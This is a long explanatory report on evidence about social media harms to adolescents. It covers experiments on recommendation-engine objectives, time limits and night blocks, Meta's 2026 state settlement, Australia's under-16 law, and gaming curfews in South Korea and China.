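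In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) argues that if social media harmed a generation, the harm came from millions of children joining and staying for years, whereas a typical trial has an adult quit for a few weeks. A girl who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so after she deletes the app. Even someone who never joined can be affected, because her friends bring the content, and perhaps the low mood, to school. Felton concludes that small effects in trials are little evidence against Haidt's position. By the same reasoning, they are also little evidence for it, and the effect of everyone leaving could be smaller than the trials suggest if the group also lost something it valued.

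Trials that assign whole groups come closer to an answer. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* announces one in Bradford, co-led by Orben, that will limit the daily social media use of thousands of teenagers. The trial will randomise groups of pupils aged 12 to 15, with anxiety as the main outcome, according to its registration, *The IRL Trial*. It received ethical approval in May 2026.

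### When a whole campus joined

Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, which accidentally created something like a group experiment. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges still waiting for it. Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. Because nearly everyone on a campus could join at once, the estimate includes effects on students who stayed off Facebook, which trials of individuals miss.

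Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed at the time. No engine was choosing posts to lengthen a session, so the harm must have come from something else, perhaps from students comparing themselves with one another. The study is some of the best evidence that social media can harm a whole group, but also a reason not to blame ranking for all of that harm.

Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet reached an area, especially among young women and girls. These studies measure effects on whole communities, but fast internet brought games, films and much else along with social media.

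### Australia's minimum age

Australia has come closest to making a whole age group leave social media. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, compares the answers 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave just before or around the start of the law with those they gave in March and April 2026.

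The children spent as much time with friends in person as before, and their wellbeing, self-esteem and psychological distress had not changed. About 65% said the law had made no difference, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. The children complained most often that talking to friends had become harder, and some felt more isolated.

This is a weak test of what would happen if everyone left, because most users stayed. The share of children with an account on a restricted platform fell only from 52.4% to 42.1%. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that in a separate study of 408 adolescents, more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Suppose the roughly 10% of children who no longer had accounts each improved by 0.2 standard deviations, several times the effect in the Facebook experiment.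 The average for all children would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for a survey of 803 to detect. The season had also changed, from the end of the school year to the middle of a term.

The social pressure on children to stay on social media may still have eased a little. The share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, and the share who thought most children their age used it fell from 85% to 74%. If those beliefs keep declining, each child will lose less by leaving. eSafety cautions that publicity about the law could explain the shift.

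In another survey, most Australian parents and children reported that the law had benefited children's mental health, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's press release *Australia Social Media Ban* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the small share of children who told eSafety that the law had affected them positively. eSafety also asked children the same questions about their mood before and after the law, without asking them to judge the cause, so its finding of no change is more reliable evidence of what had happened by then.

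### Company for those who have little

For some adolescents, an app is the main source of company. In a Pew Research Center survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times. Teenagers interviewed for *With all your friends in your pocket* said that always having someone to talk to protected them from loneliness.

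The benefit could be greatest for people who have few others like them nearby, such as a gay teenager in a small town or the only child at a school with a rare illness. They would barely affect an average over all teenagers. Before the Australian law took effect, children with relatives overseas told eSafety that they feared losing touch, and one parent worried about children in rural areas. In a British government pilot, the teenagers who relied on Snapchat to talk to friends felt most cut off when they lost it, according to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. The UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) describes the pilot, which relied on interviews. Participants also reported better sleep, wellbeing and family life.

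Haidt and Rausch answer that teenagers would probably report benefits from alcohol too. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a benefit proves a product safe, but it doesn't help a parent whose son has no friends offline. The son may be scrolling for long sessions because he is isolated, and taking away the app would leave him with fewer contacts.

Much of this companionship comes from messages rather than a ranked feed. Meta let participants in the 2020 election experiment keep Messenger and WhatsApp, so they could leave Facebook or Instagram without losing touch with everyone. Messaging also increased among Australian children after the law took effect. A teenager might therefore keep most of the social benefit if she spent half as long on the feed.

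### Apps and rankings

None of these experiments tested the effect of the ranking objective, because they removed an app or cut the time people spent on it without changing how it ranked content. People who left Instagram moved to apps such as TikTok and YouTube, which have their own recommendation engines, so that experiment compared Instagram with its rivals. If all these apps were equally harmful, switching between them wouldn't change how people felt, and the estimated effect would be close to zero.

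Age is the other large gap in the research. The biggest experiments enrolled only adults, and most of the smaller ones used students or other people in their twenties, who can usually see their friends without relying on a parent to drive them. To measure the effect of ranking alone on adolescents, a study would have to leave their friends, messages and apps in place and change only what the engine maximises. It would need to do this for whole classes at once, because a pupil who would otherwise stop scrolling earlier may stay on if her friends are still there. It would also have to record how lonely the pupils felt and how often they saw one another, as well as their minutes in the app.

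## What happens when feeds are ranked for something else?

Some companies and researchers have changed only how an app's engine ranks posts. They have replaced or supplemented predicted engagement with ratings, comments, users' stated preferences, time of posting and later visits. Each of these is also a proxy, so it can diverge from user welfare through the same mechanisms as session time.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected much of the companies' evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They held a one-day workshop for 18 people from seven large platforms and several research bodies, and combined what they heard with published and leaked documents.

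### Star ratings

Most of the star ratings behind YouTube's "valued watchtime" are predictions from a model trained to link the ratings people do give to what they watched, shared and liked. YouTube checks the predictions against real ratings that it kept out of the training data.

A ranking system could multiply predicted watch time by the chance of a high rating. Suppose it predicts 30 seconds of watch time and a 40% chance of a high rating for clip A, and 24 seconds and a 70% chance for clip B. A scores 12 and B scores 16.8, so B ranks first, whereas ranking by watch time alone would put A first.

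The estimates are rough. One platform told the workshop that its estimates typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. If estimates and actual ratings both follow bell curves, about 56 of every 100 videos in the better half by estimate are also in the better half by actual rating. An engine can still gain from such a weak signal because it picks the videos with the highest estimates. The top 1% of videos by estimate average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean estimate, so their actual ratings would average about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean rating (0.2 × 2.67).

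A larger problem is that some viewers are more likely to answer than others. Suppose 800 people watch a clip in the afternoon and would give it 4.4 stars on average, while 200 watch it late at night and would give it 2.4. The true average is 4.0. If 5% of the afternoon viewers answer but only 1% of the late ones do, the company gets 40 afternoon answers and 2 late ones, with an average of 4.3. Counting each late answer five times brings the average back to 4.0, but the estimate for all 200 late viewers then depends on two people's answers.

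In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a correction of this kind at Meta. They showed surveys at random after recommended videos, including ones people had skipped, and weighted the answers by age, region and past activity, among other things. Weighting can't correct for differences that the company doesn't record. For example, a girl who is annoyed at how late it is may close the app without answering, and the company would have no record of why.

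The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Several people at the workshop said it was hard to get any answer other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and YouTube has used a scale running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. A company can also pick the question that gives the result it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

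Few results have been published. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. A Knight-Georgetown Institute commentary nonetheless calls their use "far from pervasive", which may be true of smaller companies.

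People can be satisfied with things that are false or bad for them. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very happy with videos claiming the Earth is flat, and it lets separate judgements of quality overrule the ratings. Sleep is harder to protect this way, because a teenager could honestly give five stars to every clip she watches between 22:15 and 23:25, and all 70 minutes would count as valued.

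YouTube had been measuring satisfaction for three years when its 2019 survey found that 13% of respondents regretted how long they had stayed. Regret might have been more common without the satisfaction ratings, so the survey doesn't show that they failed. But Chapman and Steinberg report that in 2024 an internal strategy document still listed low-quality recommendations among the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing on YouTube.

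Asking about a whole session might work better. Some platforms ask people about their last session when they next open the app, which for a teenager could be the following morning. One platform at the workshop suggested this as a useful compromise between rating single posts and asking about life in general. But the answers are much scarcer, and they exclude anyone who doesn't come back.

### Comments and angry faces

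In 2018 Facebook began ranking its feed for "meaningful social interactions". It gave more weight to comments and reactions, on the theory that people gain more from talking with friends than from passively watching videos. Facebook treated comments as a sign of good conversation, but arguments also produce comments.

When Facebook ranked posts partly by reactions, users who were trying to complain about a post helped to spread it. According to an internal document quoted by Chapman and Steinberg, Mark Zuckerberg had described the angry face as a reasonable way to show dislike of a post, but the ranking system gave it four times the weight of a like. A post that drew 30 angry faces would score 120, while one that drew 100 likes would score 100.

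A 2019 analysis by Facebook's staff showed that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. In 2020, staff found that users considered posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, "good for the world" less often and "bad for the world" more often than the average post. These findings concern engagement ranking in general, so they don't isolate the effect of the 2018 change.

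The measured benefits were small or absent. Facebook kept the old ranking for some users as a comparison and found that the new one raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing between users with the changes and a comparison group that had gone six months without them. In 2021 Facebook stopped using the likelihood that people would comment on or share a political post as a reason to promote it. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

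Who reacts may be a better guide to quality than how many people react. Another internal study from 2020 found that comments that engaged a politically mixed audience were much higher quality than those popular with only one side.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's analyses compared individual posts, while *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared whole feeds. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engine would have shown each participant, and the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed together, without knowing which set each tweet came from. They judged each tweet and said whether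 they wanted to see more like it.

Users slightly preferred the engine's tweets to the newest ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The engine's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. The tweets the engine chose made users feel worse about their political opponents.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets made up the new feed. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engine's feed, and more happiness.

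The more pleasant feed that people had asked for contained less hostility towards the reader's own political side, but about as much towards the other side. It also contained fewer tweets from the other side, which was part of what made it pleasant. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents removed most of this side effect.

The engine had picked about half of the twenty tweets, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get a different result. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, with the values those users said they held. They traced the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with.

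### Newest first

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It needs no predictions, and its implicit proxy for value is recency. Before the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a largely chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

Those losses are large for a company that counts gains in tenths of a per cent. At the average of 0.1% per improvement that Kuaishou reported, a platform would need more than 220 successful launches to make up for losing a fifth of its viewing time. If ads appear at a steady rate, a fifth less time also means about a fifth fewer ads. Shorter tests understate the loss. In a similar Facebook test in 2018, time had fallen by only 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. A group of users whom Twitter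 had kept on chronological feeds since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. According to *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), platforms rank by engagement because it increases time and retention compared with chronological feeds.

Lower use did not bring a clear benefit. In the 2020 experiment, the ranking change had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, and similarly large changes have usually moved such broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because a simple list of new posts filters less for quality than the ordinary engine does. Ranking by recency also favors frequent posters, so a page that posts forty times a day takes up forty times as many places in the feed as a friend who posts once.

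The fall in time is ambiguous for the same reason. In the two-selves model, sessions get shorter if a feed becomes easier to leave, which helps the user, or less interesting, which doesn't. The Twitter figures suggest both causes. People on the ranked feed saw far more tweets, but participants in the audit welcomed the engine's choices only slightly more than the newest tweets. Much of the extra use may therefore have been worth little to them.

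*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching people between the two kinds of feed had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions and no effect on hostility between parties. None of these experiments tested a chronological feed on teenagers. That gap matters because Meta must offer a non-personalised feed under its settlement with the states (covered in the next section). *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) calls today's default feeds versus chronological ones a false choice, and argues for engines that maximise long-term value to the user.

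### When the early result is wrong

Companies accept retention more readily than any other measure of long-term value because it is also good for business. Retention results can differ sharply from the results of a short test.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality checks from ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
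| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook sent far fewer notifications | Visits down | Use and satisfaction up after about a year |

The first two results come from Cunningham and colleagues, and Facebook's analytics staff described the third in 2022. People who got fewer notifications opened the app less at first, but over the following months their visits recovered and then grew. A plausible reason is that an extra notification brings a visit the same day, while annoyance at getting too many builds up slowly, until people ignore them or turn them off. A team judging by the first few weeks would have dropped the idea.

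Companies typically test a feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In all three cases, a test of that length would probably have favoured the option that did worse in the end. So a company can sometimes gain from dropping a proxy objective, provided it waits long enough to see the results.

Bakhshi and colleagues looked for a quicker signal by asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Answers from 63,708 people predicted next-day retention better than clicks, likes or other survey questions did. When Meta added a model of these answers to the last stage of ranking, retention, engagement and content quality all improved over a 14-day test. Companies can easily adopt a change like this because it raises engagement.

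But people who can't stay away from an app also have high retention. A boy who checks Snapchat every morning to save a Streak returns as reliably as one who enjoys it, and so does a girl whose friends make all their plans there. Both could truthfully answer that they were "very likely" to come back. Within similar kinds of content, answers to the return question had a correlation of 0.63 with answers to "Was this video worth your time?" The two overlap a good deal, but about 60% of the variation in one is unexplained by the other. Bakhshi and colleagues were trying to predict return visits, and did not test whether those visits left anyone better off.

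Retention is still probably a better target than session duration. A company that maximises return visits has no direct reason to keep a teenager up for another hour if she'll be back tomorrow anyway. Kuaishou's version, which rewards a shorter gap between sessions, shows that this advantage can easily disappear.

### Buttons that few people press

Few people use feed controls, although companies often say that users can correct the feed themselves. Instagram launched a "Not Interested" feature in January 2023, but only 0.029% of users used it from November 2023 to April 2024. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users used any ranking control other than following accounts. On Twitter, between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed.

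*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% had never heard of YouTube's "Not interested" button. Those who had heard of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Tests with automated accounts found that trying to remove a topic had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, which viewers use to continue a long session.

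Defaults matter much more than optional controls. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Meta also found that young users rarely changed their settings and that some were overwhelmed by the notification options. One platform increased the use of a control as much as tenfold by making it easier to find, but a tenfold increase on Instagram would still leave use below 0.3%.

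Even when few users click to hide posts, their clicks can help improve the feeds of users who never do. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small cross that hides a post to train a model to predict what each user would dislike, and added the predictions to its ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. However, groups can manipulate this signal by organising to hide or report posts they want shown less. Some platforms limit the weight given to such signals.

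### Reranking from outside

Researchers can now test a different ranking without a company's permission, using a browser extension that reorders a feed before the user sees it. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used such an extension on X for ten days to push down posts expressing hostility between political parties. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and the other fell by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

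Stray and colleagues ran a much larger trial on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 American adults over six months from September 2024. They randomly assigned people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two promoted constructive posts, one of which also demoted toxic posts. The others added news from reliable outlets, replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, or replaced them with posts that went against political stereotypes.

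| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Change |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day (22 seconds) |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day (12 seconds) |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day (19 seconds) |
| Hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experience, as users rated it | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Wellbeing | No detectable effect |

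The increase on X is the most surprising result, because an outside team should not have been able to add any time if X's engine was already getting as much as possible from these users. The trial covered only desktop browsers, though, so some of the changes in time could reflect people switching to or from their phones. The fall in user experience came mainly from the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. A feed can evidently make people a little less hostile while being less pleasant to read.

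The lack of an effect on wellbeing is weak evidence that ranking doesn't matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group. The final survey in this trial drew 3,739 responses across all six groups, although measuring the same people beforehand somewhat reduces the number needed. The alternative rankings were also designed mainly to reduce political hostility, and none was designed to help people stop scrolling or get to sleep.

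No minors took part in this trial, the Twitter audit or the 2020 chronological-feed experiment. The companies' own tests covered users in general, and an average can hide a large effect on a few. People at the workshop pointed out that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous for a girl with an eating disorder.

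One alternative is to judge a ranking by how it affects the users it serves worst. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 proposal by Singh and colleagues for YouTube's recommendation engine that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, instead of for the average user. A company could apply the same method to the teenagers who stay up latest, but only if it counted their viewing after midnight as a harm.

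## Do limits on time work?

A time limit does not change the ranking objective. If a company allows teenagers two hours a day, its engine can still fill those hours with whatever keeps them watching, and the company gains as much as before when a teenager's daily use rises from 30 minutes to 60. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, compared the idea to rationing alcohol or cigarettes. "It's still as bad for you because of what's getting delivered," he told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*.

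The comparison omits that a tight enough limit also reduces what the engine gains from shortcuts. In the earlier session formula, a viewer of half-minute clips continues after each one with probability p. If a limit ends the session after n clips, the expected number of clips is (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) instead of 1/(1 − p). Suppose the engine finds a shortcut that raises p from 0.98 to 0.99, and the viewer has one session a day.

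| Daily limit | Expected session at p = 0.98 | At p = 0.99 | Gain from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 minutes | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Two hours | 24.8 minutes | 45.5 minutes | 20.7 minutes |
| One hour | 22.8 minutes | 35.0 minutes | 12.2 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 13.9 minutes | 16.6 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

A two-hour limit leaves most of the reward for prolonging sessions in place, while a 20-minute limit removes about 90% of it. A company under a tight limit would probably work harder to bring people back every day or show more ads per minute.

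### Reminders and passcodes

Companies offered voluntary limits long before any court required them. Since 2023, TikTok has set a default 60-minute daily limit for users under 18. A teenager who reaches it can enter a passcode to continue, so the limit is effectively a reminder. According to internal company documents, its uptake was between 77% and 91%, compared with about 1.5% for breaks that users have to switch on themselves. On Instagram, 0.4% of teenagers used the break reminder.

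As with hidden like counts, the default probably explains most of the gap. But a tool that is on for nearly everyone can still do very little. NPR reported in October 2024 that average use in TikTok's own test of its limit fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Once a tool is on, its effect depends on friction, meaning the effort it takes to carry on. Typing TikTok's passcode takes a few seconds, and a teenager has to do it only once in an evening. Switching off autoplay on Netflix also adds little effort, but does so after every episode, which may be why it shortened sessions in Schaffner and colleagues' experiment.

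The reminder may have helped some teenagers even though the average fall was only 1.5 minutes. One in twenty could have cut down by half an hour while the rest ignored it, which would be a decent result for a tool aimed at people who want to stop. Adults in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used social media substantially less when they could set limits for themselves.

TikTok had also decided in advance to accept at most a 5% fall in use from its screen-time features. For someone who uses the app for four hours a day, a 5% fall is 12 minutes. The cap protected the proxy objective from a feature meant to help users. A tool that got heavy users down to two hours a day would have counted as a failure if it lowered average use by more than 5%.

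### What Meta agreed to

Meta accepted limits that teenagers can't dismiss when it settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on August 26, 2026, eight days into the Oakland trial. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The company will pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. Some outlets give $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas.

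The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the settlement's main terms for users under 18. Some of these terms become stricter if other platforms agree to similar ones.

| Term | As agreed | If rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours | One hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
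| Notification block at night | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | No change listed |
| Notification block on school days | 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. | No change listed |

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together and resets at midnight, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta's Historic Settlement with State Attorneys General*. The night block stops teenagers from using the next day's allowance just after midnight. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can report concerns to the attorneys general. The safeguards apply only in the United States, and most will last ten years.

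Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night block. Parental controls usually help children whose parents set them up, but this arrangement protects children whose parents never look at the settings, because they stay under the limit. It is weaker for a child who keeps arguing, because a tired parent may lift the limit for good.

No term in the California summary governs what Meta's ranking system maximises. The closest is the option of a non-personalised feed, which here means a chronological one. EPIC, an American privacy group, calls this the settlement's most significant lever against compulsive use but objects that teenagers have to opt in to it. It also points out that Meta may still use behavioural data to work out how to keep people on its apps.

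The option to opt out of the algorithmic feed will probably have a small effect on average use. Suppose 5% of teenagers opt out, which is in the middle of the range for Twitter users who opted out of the ranked feed, and their use falls by 10%, as it did for adults on Instagram's chronological feed in 2020. Average use would then fall by 0.5%. Parents who supervise an account can make the non-algorithmic feed their teenager's default, but Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* that users who have opted into that feed will still be able to open the algorithmic one.

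Meta's deadlines run from 27 August, the first business day after the court entered judgment (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). Instagram announced that the first changes, including the feed option, would arrive in December 2026, with more protections in 2027. It is therefore too early to measure the settlement's effects.

### The same girl under the new rules

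Suppose the 15-year-old uses Instagram from 16:30 to 16:50 and from 22:15 to 23:25. Her 90 minutes are under the daily limit and she stops before midnight, so neither rule affects her. The notification block could help if an alert brings her back at 22:15.

A stricter limit of one hour would leave her 40 minutes to use in bed, so she would have to stop at 10:55 p.m., half an hour earlier. At the bedroom study's rate of 3 minutes of sleep lost for every 10 on a screen in bed, she would sleep about 9 minutes more. A block from 10 p.m. would prevent the whole session in bed and give her about 21 more minutes of sleep, if she does nothing else on her phone.

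An adolescent might respond to a curfew by scrolling earlier, from 20:50 to 22:00. Her daily total would stay the same, so a company that judged the curfew by session duration would see no effect. But Brosnan and colleagues found that screen time in the two hours before bed made no difference to total sleep, so she could gain nearly all the sleep benefit without reducing her screen time. A curfew can therefore work even if it doesn't reduce use, which is a reason to judge limits by sleep rather than screen time.

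Some researchers expect the existing block to help too. The paediatrician Jason Nagata told Michigan Public's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) that it could make a big difference to teenagers' mental health. His analysis of a long-running study of American children found that a large proportion used their phones between midnight and 4 a.m., most often for social media. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein expects the notification blocks to reduce problematic use, because many young people say they have tried to stop and can't.

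### One company out of four

A limit on Meta's apps doesn't restrict the other apps on the same phone. Lauren Hale, who studies sleep at Stony Brook University, and colleagues estimated how much this matters in a letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They used records of teenagers' app use from the study that Nagata had analysed to calculate what the settlement's rules would have blocked. Spangler (2026) reports the results in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*.

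| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five major platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour limit: share of teenagers it would affect | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Two-hour limit: use it would prevent on heavy days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Midnight block: share of users it would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Midnight block: use it would prevent on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications blocked, on average | 9 | 25 |
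| School-hours notifications blocked, on average | 14 | 37 |

Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on the five platforms. More than nine in ten spent less than two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, so the daily limit would not change Meta's incentive to lengthen their sessions.

The midnight block affects far more people but cuts little time from each late night. At the bedroom study's rate, cutting 10 minutes would add 3 minutes of sleep, and cutting 37 would add about 11. That rate comes from younger children, most of whom were in bed well before midnight, and the true rate could be higher after midnight on school nights. In another paper, published in October, Hale and two colleagues found that young people slept over 20 minutes less on nights when they used their phones more than usual.

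Hale describes the estimates as an outer limit. Some parents will lift the restrictions, and some teenagers will move to another app. When adults left Facebook in the 2020 election experiment, they spent around three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps. If teenagers who hit Meta's limit did the same, the 58 minutes saved on a heavy day would shrink to about 15. The share for teenagers may be lower, since those adults lost Facebook for weeks and had time to form new habits, or higher, because a 15-year-old cut off mid-evening probably opens TikTok within seconds.

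In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta calls on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another." Meta has an interest in restraining its competitors, but the research supports the claim.

The states also have a financial reason to want YouTube and TikTok to adopt similar features, including a one-hour limit. They receive about $5.3 billion of the settlement only if both companies do so and together pay as much as Meta. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors.

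TikTok settled with one state, Alabama, about a month after Meta's agreement. The state gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Some of the wording is identical to Meta's, but Keller judges the product commitments pretty weak by comparison. If other states accept the same deal, the weaker terms could become standard for TikTok, and teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram could still switch to TikTok.

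### Laws that reach the feed

Several governments have tried to regulate feeds as well as time spent on platforms. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving minors a feed based on data about them or sending them notifications about that feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for applying it.

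California passed a similar law the same year. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025, and two months later Meta filed its own challenge. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) argues that a feed is speech because it is the work of employees who write moderation policies and design the algorithms that choose posts. The California law now covers users whom a company knows to be minors. From January 2027, companies must also take reasonable steps to identify minors.

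Both laws restrict the data an engine may use, not what it maximises. A platform could comply by showing every teenager the same popular videos, chosen because they hold the average viewer longest. Teenagers would watch less, but perhaps not much less. In the Netflix simulation, recommending the same popular titles to everyone cut engagement by 12%. The objective would be unchanged, but the engine could no longer use a girl's habit of watching sad clips at night to keep her watching, which is the most worrying way to lengthen sessions.

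The European Commission has come closest to regulating the engine's objective itself. On 6 February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommendation engine, breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large platforms. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. It suggested remedies including effective screen breaks, including at night, and changes to the recommendation engine.

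The Commission's preliminary finding imposes no penalties or obligations on TikTok, which rejected it and has the right to respond before the Commission decides. A final decision against the company could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission would also have to specify how TikTok's recommendation engine should change and how to verify the changes, and regulators have little experience with either.

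Australia's minimum age of 16 is meant to keep younger users off platforms, not to change how platforms rank content. Platforms face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to comply, and by mid-January 2026 they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15, so many must have been second accounts or ones that nobody used. In eSafety's survey of children, the share with an account fell by only about ten percentage points. The number of accounts removed or restricted is therefore a poor guide to how many children have left.

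### What gaming curfews did

South Korea and China limited gaming years before anyone limited feeds. From November 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's block. Children could get round the ban by using a parent's identity number, and it did not cover mobile games, which were becoming more popular. In the *Journal of Adolescent Health* in 2018, Choi and colleagues reported from national surveys that the ban had almost no practical effect on how long adolescents spent online. The government abolished the ban at the start of 2022 and let families choose their own hours.

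In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023, *Nature Human Behaviour*) analysed over 7 billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming. The average account became slightly more likely to be played heavily in any given week. But the records did not show players' ages. If minors accounted for 6% of play and cut theirs by half, the total would fall by 3%, and growth in play among adults could easily offset that.

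China tightened the limit in 2021 to one hour, from 8 p.m. to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Tencent, the country's largest games company, reported that minors' share of time on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% in September 2021. The drop probably reflects a real change, but Tencent can count only the players it recognises as minors. A boy who plays on his grandmother's account would count as an adult, so evading the limit this way would also lower the figure.

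Neither country offers a close parallel to Meta's limits. Teenagers might work harder to get round a block on Instagram than one on a game, because a group of friends is harder to replace. But Meta estimates age partly from behaviour, so using someone else's birth date may not work for long. The Korean restriction is the more worrying comparison for the midnight block, because it also covered only some of the services children could use at night.

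### Age checks, speech and support

Any limit for teenagers depends on knowing who is a teenager. Within a year, Meta must reduce the share of minors it wrongly treats as adults to 3% at ages 13 to 15 and 10% at ages 16 and 17. Those minors could still have an adult's unlimited account. Béjar, who criticises the settlement for leaving recommendations unchanged, considers this part reasonably good. In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, he said, "Meta should be measured on effectiveness, not effort."

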